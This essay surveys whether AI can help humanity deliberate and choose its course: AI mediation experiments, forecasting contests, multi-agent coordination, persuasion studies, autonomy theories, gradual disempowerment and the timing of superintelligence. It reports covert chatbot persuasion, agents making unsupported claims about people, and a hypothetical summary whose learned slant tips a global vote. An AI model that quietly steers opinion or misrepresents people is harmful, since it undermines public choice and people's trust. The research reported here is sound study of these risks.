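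How the program counts votes matters because many drafts are nearly identical. Suppose three of the five members favour a compromise that the model has worded in three ways, and each prefers a different wording. The other two members both put a rival statement first. If the program counted only first choices, the rival would win with two votes against one for each wording. The Schulze method, which the 2026 paper gives as an example, compares statements in pairs, so each wording of the compromise beats the rival by three votes to two. Arrow's theorem still applies to the Schulze method, which gives up the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on a third. An extra draft can therefore change which of two others ranks higher.

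### The contest with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a large bonus if their group preferred theirs. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent.

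Members endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for length (the machine's averaged 126 words, against 105). Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view.

This was a modest win over amateurs, who couldn't revise their statements after hearing critiques. Professional mediators might have done better. But the machine used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and one built on a current model might well win more easily.

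Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. If 80 per cent of a group agree with a proposal and 20 per cent disagree, the group's agreement score is 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. In other groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their scores did not change.

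People therefore seem to need more than exposure to other views, but they may not need AI. When a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members' opinions converged in a similar way. This result is only suggestive because it came from an exploratory analysis, but the researchers think private mediation may explain the convergence better than anything specific to AI.

The machine's statements reflected both majority and minority opinions. In divided groups, minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36 per cent.

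The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met for three one-hour sessions in 2023. They found some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not move. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine cannot check facts, so a group could have agreed on a statement based on a mistake. The researchers surveyed people only immediately before and after deliberation, so it is unclear whether the agreement lasted.

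### Later experiments and objections

AI can also prepare people to talk to one another directly. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

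The groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, with more developed reasons and more respect for counterarguments. On average, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups did better than the average video group. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed, where it would be most useful.

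The comparison with written reflection makes this one of the better tests of what AI adds. But the language model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, so it may have favoured the style of reasoning the chatbot encouraged. Li and colleagues reduced this worry by checking its scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages. People changed their opinions by about the same amount in all three conditions, but chatbot users mostly changed theirs before the discussion, while the others mostly changed theirs during it.

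*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) covers 711 Americans who discussed politics online in three-minute rounds. Some received AI suggestions while they typed, and others did not. The suggestions could make people less likely to separate into like-minded networks, though three-minute chats are very different from an assembly.

Some people don't want AI to take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This could make an AI-facilitated assembly less representative, because the people most likely to object to its methods might not attend.

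Other critics object to making agreement the aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be structured around consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement that openly records their disagreement.

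That reply is fair, but endorsement is a weak measure of collective judgement. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both endorse a statement that energy should be safe, clean and affordable, and be no closer to deciding whether to build a reactor. People using the Habermas Machine also never question one another, so they may agree on a text without examining each other's reasons closely.

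### Could people mediate for the whole world?

If all 8.2 billion people formed groups of five, there would be 1.64 billion groups. A human mediator who took 20 groups a day through one question, 200 days a year, would handle 4,000 groups a year, so about 410,000 mediators could take everyone through it in that time. This would be an enormous project, but the world already employs tens of millions of schoolteachers. A shortage of mediators therefore doesn't show that humanity needs AI.

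AI has a clearer advantage in combining what the groups say. Tessler and colleagues noted that Gemini 1.5, a language model from 2024, could process a thousand opinions at once. If models summarised opinions in batches of a thousand, three rounds would reduce 8.2 billion opinions to about eight summaries. Delegates from groups of ten would need nine rounds. If every summary kept 90 per cent of what mattered, 73 per cent would remain after three rounds, compared with 39 per cent after nine. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because condensing a thousand opinions into one text loses more than condensing ten. The experiments also used groups of no more than five, and a random sample would make most of this summarising unnecessary.

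Faster mediators don't give people more time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so their attention limits how much they can take part. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf.

AI representatives might agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares human groups with groups of language models that started from the humans' beliefs. Between 52 and 57 per cent of comparable human groups reached full consensus, and the groups of models reached it far more often. The models also modestly overstated how much discussion improved the groups' answers. If AI representatives of eight billion people announced an agreement, those people would still have to find out whether they themselves agreed.

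### Can AI foresee the consequences?

AI forecasters have caught up with the best human ones on questions about the near future. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the ten best AI programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
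|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots had said 70 per cent and the professionals 80 per cent, for example, the bots would score about −13. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. But the four best individual forecasters were still human, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12, so the choice of bots matters.

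In the spring contest, Metaculus asked both teams 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. All the events the questions covered took place within about five months.

A more disputed comparison is with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams.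 Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. It mostly doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, because the professionals there make new forecasts every season and can talk to one another.

ForecastBench also gives forecasters current prediction market prices for some questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten those prices. Prediction markets, which people can run without AI, may therefore forecast as well as the best AI systems on such questions, although bots may now do some of the trading.

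AI forecasts are much cheaper than those of human teams, and this is probably AI's most useful contribution to foresight so far. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A government that wanted forecasts for a thousand versions of a policy would have to pay human teams millions of dollars, and would struggle to find enough of them.

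But choosing a policy requires conditional forecasts, which compare what would happen if people adopted it with what would happen if they didn't. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

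Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose voters tend to elect the opposition when the economy is already weak. A forecaster might correctly predict that the economy will do badly if the opposition wins, even though electing it would do no harm. To isolate the effect of the election, a forecaster has to consider many other conditions at once. Ten true-or-false conditions give 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human team to consider, but AI could do it.

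Such causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody can rerun history with a different election result. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Success there would be encouraging, but the real world is harder to forecast than the game.

Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI, which may matter more than anything else for humanity's course. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September.

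To choose its course, humanity would need conditional forecasts that reach decades ahead. The Metaculus results show that AI can match experts over a few months. Nobody will know for a long time how well today's systems predict events twenty years ahead. Until then, the best evidence may come from slow processes such as population growth, which human forecasters already predict well.

### Making and keeping agreements

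A good mediator can sometimes find a deal that neither side has noticed. Suppose a customer wants a refund and a public apology from a shop. The customer values the refund at 80 points and the apology at 20. The shop values keeping the money at 30 points and avoiding the apology at 70. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If the shop pays the refund and doesn't apologise, the customer gets 80 and the shop gets 70.

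AI mediators seem to be good at finding such trades. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), buyers and sellers gained more in total with an AI mediator than with a human one when the dispute left room for joint gains. The AI mediators suggested trade-offs more than five times as often as the human mediators. This may explain the better deals, though the experiment did not establish that. If it does, human mediators could get better deals without AI by learning to suggest more trade-offs.

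A smaller study of preparation for negotiations found less difference. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compares 20 people prepared by AI with 18 prepared by human mediators. Both kinds of preparation increased people's trust in the mediator and their confidence in the outcome. Only the human mediators made people significantly more confident as negotiators, and neither kind made people more willing to see the other side's point of view. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed real differences.

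The main difficulty in an arms race is that neither side can be sure the other will keep its word. A reliable way to detect cheating would help more than finding a trade, and researchers have done a good deal of work designing such methods for agreements about AI.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks. States would first declare what they are doing, and inspectors would then try to account for all large-scale computing used for AI, so that none would be left for a forbidden project. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but add that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. So where states let inspectors in, people may be able to do much of the checking themselves.

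These designs are for checking on AI, and most don't test AI as an inspector. There seems to be no published trial of AI verifying a treaty between rival states. If an AI inspector kept a state's secrets and rivals trusted it, it could provide a kind of inspection that human inspectors can't easily match.

### An agent for everyone, or one each?

If AI agents come to negotiate for people and states, the results will depend on how the agents work together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where users' requests competed for something scarce. The table gives results for teams whose agents could communicate, with all agents built on the model Claude Opus 5.

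| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic | Patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

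In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The agents usually sent that request to whichever agent was placing the order, but that agent often placed the order before seeing the message. Some agents also made unsupported claims about people. With the computing budget, agents in larger teams often did nothing. When teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

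Better rules fixed much of the problem. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. A team leader also helped with the computing budget. The best-led teams beat the single agent with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

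These experiments had no human teams for comparison, so they can't show whether people would have coordinated better. They do show that giving everyone a capable agent isn't enough to ensure coordination. A single agent for all of humanity would be close to Bostrom's singleton, and rival states would be unlikely to accept it. If each state had its own agent, nearly 200 agents would have to coordinate. They would need procedures and someone with authority to set priorities, which states already find it hard to agree on.

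Agents can also fail because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents that saw the same record could complete up to eight jobs. Groups built on a model called Sol completed 6.0 on average. When each agent in a group received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, it fell to 5.1. The agents chose the main option about equally often in both cases, so the different numbers seem to have helped by spreading out the choices within each group. The fishers of Alanya had solved a similar problem in the 1970s by drawing lots for fishing sites.

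### Consulting the world with AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, has used AI to help facilitate and translate international discussions. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six such "Global Dialogues" in 2025, in which more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries discussed their hopes and fears about AI.

The project looks for views that bridge divisions as well as for majorities. Suppose people fall into two equal camps. One proposal has the support of 95 per cent of the first camp and 25 per cent of the second, or 60 per cent overall. Another has 55 per cent in both. The first proposal wins on total support, but the second wins if each is judged by its support in the camp that likes it least. This second rule can help people find a common aim, though it can also favour proposals that are too bland to divide anyone. People could apply it by hand, since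 it only requires a record of who supported what.

Reaching people in many countries is not new either. Gallup interviewed about thirteen times as many people, in 125 countries, for its climate survey. AI adds a way for thousands of people who share no language to respond to one another's views. A survey does not offer this, and human translators could hardly provide it at that scale. Discussions at the 2026 global assembly on food went deeper, but involved far fewer people.

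It is harder to find decisions that the dialogues have changed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* lists informing specific decisions about AI development among its aims, and invites AI companies, governments and other organisations to submit questions. The project reports that institutions use the results in policy and in decisions about releasing AI systems, but describes this influence only in general terms. Partners join voluntarily and can ignore answers they don't like. The dialogues may therefore improve shared reflection, but the project has not yet shown that they give humanity more power to act on it.

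## If AI takes part, is the choice still humanity's own?

An AI system might help millions of people reach a common position that isn't really their own. If all AI-assisted reflection has this problem, AI cannot make humanity autonomous, however well it mediates or forecasts. And if humanity can't choose its course without AI either, it can't become autonomous.

Sandberg's condition is that AI be "meaningfully part of the authentic human reflection". A spelling checker would hardly count as a meaningful part, and an AI that decided everything would leave no human reflection to be part of. Sandberg does not define "authentic", so applying the condition requires deciding what makes reflection people's own when AI does some of the work.

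### A slightly tilted summary

Suppose the United Nations holds a worldwide vote on whether to allow outdoor tests of dimming sunlight to cool the planet. A million people write letters, and an AI system condenses them into ten pages that everyone reads before voting. Every sentence in the summary is accurate, but it opens with the harms people fear and leaves the benefits they hope for until page six. Nobody asked for this order, which the system learned in training. A majority votes against the tests, though 52 per cent would have voted for them after reading an even-handed summary.

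On one account, the choice is humanity's own if people endorse the result afterwards. This is easy to check, and it respects people's opinion of what they have done. But most voters may well endorse the ban on tests because they judge it using beliefs they got from the summary. People also readily defend choices they never made. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the face they found most attractive, and researchers then showed them a different one. Most didn't notice the switch and went on to explain why they had chosen the second face.

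*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes a harsher comparison, to American slavery. Slavery's defenders pointed to slaves who seemed happy, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook imagines an AI that acts in everyone's best interests but leaves humanity like a ward under a guardian. The comparison is limited because nobody forces the voters in the example to do anything, but it does show that contentment is poor evidence of autonomy when the arrangement may have produced it.

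On a better account, a choice is a group's own if its members would accept how they reached it once they understood the process. This applies Christman's test to a group. The voters would probably be angry to learn that the order of the pages had decided the outcome, so the ban fails the test. The test is hard to apply because it is hypothetical. Somebody has to judge what millions of people would say if they understood the process, and even developers can't fully explain why a model puts one argument before another.

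People can avoid some of this guesswork by agreeing on rules beforehand. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) points out that people can accept a rule about who speaks next without accepting what that person will say. Voters could likewise agree that the summary will give each argument space in proportion to the number of letters containing it. Anyone could then check the proportions by counting, although this would not reveal a slanted tone.

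The remaining account depends on whether people can contest the result, leave the arrangement and reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't disempower people, because they may still have effective decision rights, other options to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the example, the organisers could publish the letters, let anyone commission a rival summary and repeat the vote after five years. No country could opt out of a dimmer sky, though, so reversal matters more here than leaving.

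These rights are of little use if nobody notices the tilt, and a slight tilt is easy to miss. Reading all the letters at two minutes each would take one person nearly 17 years of full-time work. But a group of sceptics could read 1,000 randomly chosen letters in about 33 hours, estimate the share in favour of the tests to within about 3 percentage points, and use what they read to judge whether the summary's emphasis was fair. They would probably miss rare arguments, since an argument made in one of every 10,000 letters has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

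The accounts give different verdicts when the details change:

| Version of the case | Do people endorse the result? | Would they accept the process? | Can they contest and reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tilt, popular result, vote repeated every five years | Yes | No | Only on paper |
| Tilt announced and accepted in advance, popular result, permanent decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Even-handed summary, public letters, repeatable vote, result widely regretted | No | Yes | Yes |

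A decision that humanity later regrets can still be its own, just as a bad marriage can be a person's own choice, so later endorsement isn't necessary. The best of the three accounts is that a choice is humanity's own if people accept the process that produced it. The best safeguard is the power to contest and reverse a choice, because people can use it to find out whether they accept the process. Without that power, a choice might belong to the people who made it but not to those who come later.

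### How much can AI sway people?

AI often succeeds when it tries to persuade people in conversation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Some talked for about seven minutes with a model that urged them to sign a real petition, while others chatted about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

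The models mostly got people who already supported a petition to sign it, and the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. An AI could therefore distort a consultation by encouraging one side to write in, even if it changed no one's mind.

AI persuasion seems much weaker in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue subtly against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

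Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the quiet group never came across the argument, even though the researchers had added features to bring the subject up more often. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

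This is partly reassuring about chatbots. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could also train a model to persuade. Quiet persuasion failed partly because the subject rarely came up, whereas everyone who votes after a consultation may read the same summary.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a study closer to the example, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 participants mock search results on disputed health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also lowered support for policies by 0.23 standard deviations, while those that stressed benefits barely changed it.

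If opinions on the sunlight tests follow a bell curve, a shift of just over 0.05 standard deviations would overturn a 52 per cent majority. A shift of 0.23 would cut support to about 43 per cent. The quiet chatbot's effect of 0.034 would leave it at about 51 per cent, and the tests would go ahead. People who had argued about the question for months would probably shift less than someone glancing at a search page, but even a small shift could change the result of a close vote.

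Human editors slant their summaries too. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI summaries made news less politically biased overall, though some still leaned. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9 per cent got right-leaning summaries and 1 per cent got left-leaning ones. Neutral articles from left-leaning outlets similarly got left-leaning summaries more often than right-leaning ones. An AI summary of the letters might therefore be fairer than one by a newspaper or a ministry.

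A single AI system can bias everyone's opinions in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 editors each wrote for different readers and shifted those readers' opinions by 0.2 standard deviations in a random direction. The shifts would mostly cancel out, typically moving the electorate's average opinion by about 0.006 standard deviations. One model with the same bias would move it by 0.2. Editors who went to the same schools have similar biases, so theirs would cancel less, but using several independently built models would still make a consultation safer.

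### A narrower range of views

A summary can also leave views out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that 18 language models tended to under-represent minority views when summarising people's opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had language models summarise them. Another 4,500 participants wrote down their own opinions and judged how well a summary represented them. The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and used it to test the 18 models.

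The small model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's, and the correlation for general-purpose language models never exceeded 0.4. Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's summary is therefore a weak safeguard. Letting people criticise a draft may be a better safeguard, since minority opinions gained weight in the Habermas Machine's statements after members had criticised the first draft.

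AI may also narrow the range of ideas people think of. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, 293 people wrote very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas better on average, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were also more alike, so although each writer had a good reason to accept the help, the group produced less variety.

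Stories differ from political arguments, and a model can also show people views they would never have met. But shared reflection could suffer because a missing idea is harder to notice than a biased one. If most of the million letter writers had asked the same model what to say, even a fair summary of their letters would cover a narrow range of views. Organisers could easily ask people to write a first draft without AI.

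### Losing the ability to judge

People can contest an AI's work only if they can still judge it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which human deliberation looks slow, so institutions delegate more to AI, people lose practice, and eventually nobody can object. Krook also expects people to lose skills such as critical thinking. Both are arguments about the future and don't measure any loss.

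Researchers have measured narrower skills. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

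Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but when they took an exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, which largely removed the harm.

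Learning algebra is very different from judging humanity's future, and there seems to be no comparable study of citizens who rely on AI for political judgement. Still, the Turkish result fits the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a chatbot that only asked questions led to better discussions. Reliance probably does the most damage when a system gives people finished conclusions, as a ten-page summary more or less does.

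### Do institutions listen because they need people?

Even a fair consultation may achieve nothing if governments can ignore it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could make it possible for governments to ignore people, even if no AI system seeks power. People influence institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour. Governments that mistreat people too badly risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse orders.

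If AI did most of this work, governments and firms would lose that reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. Elections and public consultations might continue but matter less. The problem could also spread beyond the economy, as companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would help support people, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

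The comparison with oil states is only suggestive. Norway already had strong institutions when it found huge oil reserves in the late 1960s, and it has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. This suggests that people who secure their rights early can keep them. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

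*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, objects that people would still own companies and hold office. Truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing control, and a gradual process would give them time to respond. On this view, if AI systems follow human aims, a few people gaining most of the power is a more likely danger than humanity as a whole losing control.

That may be a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it does little to show that humanity would keep its autonomy, which would also suffer if a few hundred owners and officials chose everyone's course. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. English kings noticed they were losing that power, though, and fought a civil war over it. People might also fight to keep theirs.

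In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks accounts like this one leave out such conflict. They include feedback that makes the loss of power worse but none that slows it, and they assume AI will spread in much the same way under very different governments. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI.

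People will probably resist, and any forecast should include that. But the screenwriters won protections largely because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. Employers could replace the Luddites, and their resistance failed. People would therefore do better to write their rights into law while institutions still need people.

### Choosing for those who come later

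In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. People who own aircraft or radio stations, for example, can use them against people who don't. Lewis thought that earlier generations hold a similar power over later ones. Each generation shapes the next but also partly rebels against the one before, which limits any one generation's control. He feared that if a generation learned to design its descendants' minds at will, all later generations would be weaker.

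Within that generation, only a small group, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would decide what everyone else should value. Having come to see values as something to manufacture, they would have only their own impulses left to guide them.

AI could give this power to whoever trains the systems that later generations use to think. Today's developers have far less control than Lewis imagined, since they often fail to get the behaviour they want. But people can inherit unintended influences just as easily as planned ones. If models learned from old summaries of the sunlight debate, the summaries' emphasis on harm could pass into textbooks and advice, and someone born in 2080 might take it for common sense.

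Every generation binds the next to some extent, for example by teaching it a language or driving a species extinct. Lewis accepted this but distinguished two ways of teaching. Old birds teach young ones to fly as they do themselves, while a poultry keeper raises young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. By analogy, developers who let the public question an AI system's values, and who accept correction themselves, are closer to the old birds than to the poultry keeper. Later generations would also need the practical ability to retrain or replace the system.

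### Teachers, books and borrowed ideas

If outside influence alone made a choice inauthentic, no human choice would ever have been authentic, because nobody has ever reflected without it. Children learn to reason from parents and teachers they didn't choose, in a language they didn't invent, and societies have long done part of their thinking through courts and books. Cavalli quotes Castoriadis, who called the idea of autonomy without any external influence "a philosophical fantasy" and described autonomy as an ongoing process.

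Help can also make people more autonomous. A deaf person with an interpreter has more say in a meeting, and a patient who understands her options can refuse a treatment she would otherwise have accepted. In the sunlight consultation, AI could let a herder who can't write dictate a letter in her own language and then read her the strongest arguments against her view. Without such help, the organisers might hear mostly from educated people who write in English. Even a slightly biased summary of everyone's letters could reflect humanity better than a perfect summary of letters from that group alone.

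People can escape the influence of teachers and books partly because nobody designed it as a single system. A pupil can find another teacher, and a library holds books that contradict one another. By contrast, a few companies build the leading AI models, and the models' influence changes whenever the companies update them. This doesn't make AI-assisted reflection inauthentic, but it gives people more reason to insist on rival systems and public records than they had with teachers.

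AI might even give people the time to reflect together. *Rules Before Oracles* notes that Athenian citizens had time to deliberate because slaves did much of the work, and argues that machines could now free everyone in the same way. It adds that people will spend this time on whatever their institutions encourage, which need not be politics. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the automation that frees people to deliberate would also give governments less reason to listen to them.

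## Does the answer affect whether AI should be slowed down?

If people will have less influence over governments once machines do most of the work, slowing AI down would give them more time to use the influence they have now. A humanity that can reflect together and act on the result could use that time to decide what it wants from AI and write the decision into law. If it can't do this without AI, a delay would be less useful, though it would still give engineers more time to make AI safer, which doesn't require worldwide agreement about aims. But during a delay, people would go on dying of diseases that more advanced AI might cure.

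### The Long Reflection

The most ambitious plan for using such time is the Long Reflection, which William MacAskill and Toby Ord popularized. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level. It would then work out what it values before taking any step it couldn't undo, such as settling other star systems. According to *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, humanity would slow or postpone other high-stakes changes in technology and society throughout this period.

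Proposed lengths for a long reflection vary widely. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes Ord's "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. Some defenders read these figures as how long it would be worth taking if necessary, not as forecasts. If humanity could last a billion years, ten thousand years of thought would take 0.001 per cent of that time, while a permanent mistake could spoil nearly all the rest.

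Sandberg objects to the usual view that the Long Reflection should come after humanity has dealt with the most pressing existential risks, because dealing with those risks presumably requires virtues such as patience and caution. He thinks people should gradually improve their institutions, understanding and ways of coordinating, or "make the tools to make the tools". These improvements would help against present dangers and make a later reflection meaningful. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly questions whether humanity's strategy divides neatly into two stages.

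Sandberg's objection is strong. If unaided humanity can't reflect and act together, it may never reach the secure period. If it got there by luck, it might spend ten thousand years without arriving at a judgement. Supporters of the idea don't necessarily expect people to manage as they are now. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a Global Priorities Institute description in which humanity reflects "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability".

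Hanson calls the Long Reflection a "spectacularly bad idea". It would be hard to enforce, because somebody would have to spend centuries stopping every impatient group from settling space, and an authority strong enough to do that might never give up its power. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. That is plausible, since people often find out what they value by trying things. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson has different values and doesn't much mind a future that contains little of what people value today. This may explain Hanson's hostility, but it doesn't solve the problem of enforcement.

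### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If launching it had a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch would still raise life expectancy as long as

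(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, while 2.5 per cent of people die each year from other causes. After one year the risk is 45 per cent, so a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 0.975 × 0.55, or about 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for launching immediately. If the risk fell by only a hundredth each year, the chance after a year would be about 49 per cent, so waiting would be worse than launching immediately.

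The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The rate of safety progress is r, which equals −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year. When the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the results are:

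| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Greater confidence in humanity's abilities is not always a reason to delay AI for longer, at least when it comes to safety research. Waiting helps only if people can use the time, and if they use it very well, they don't need much of it.

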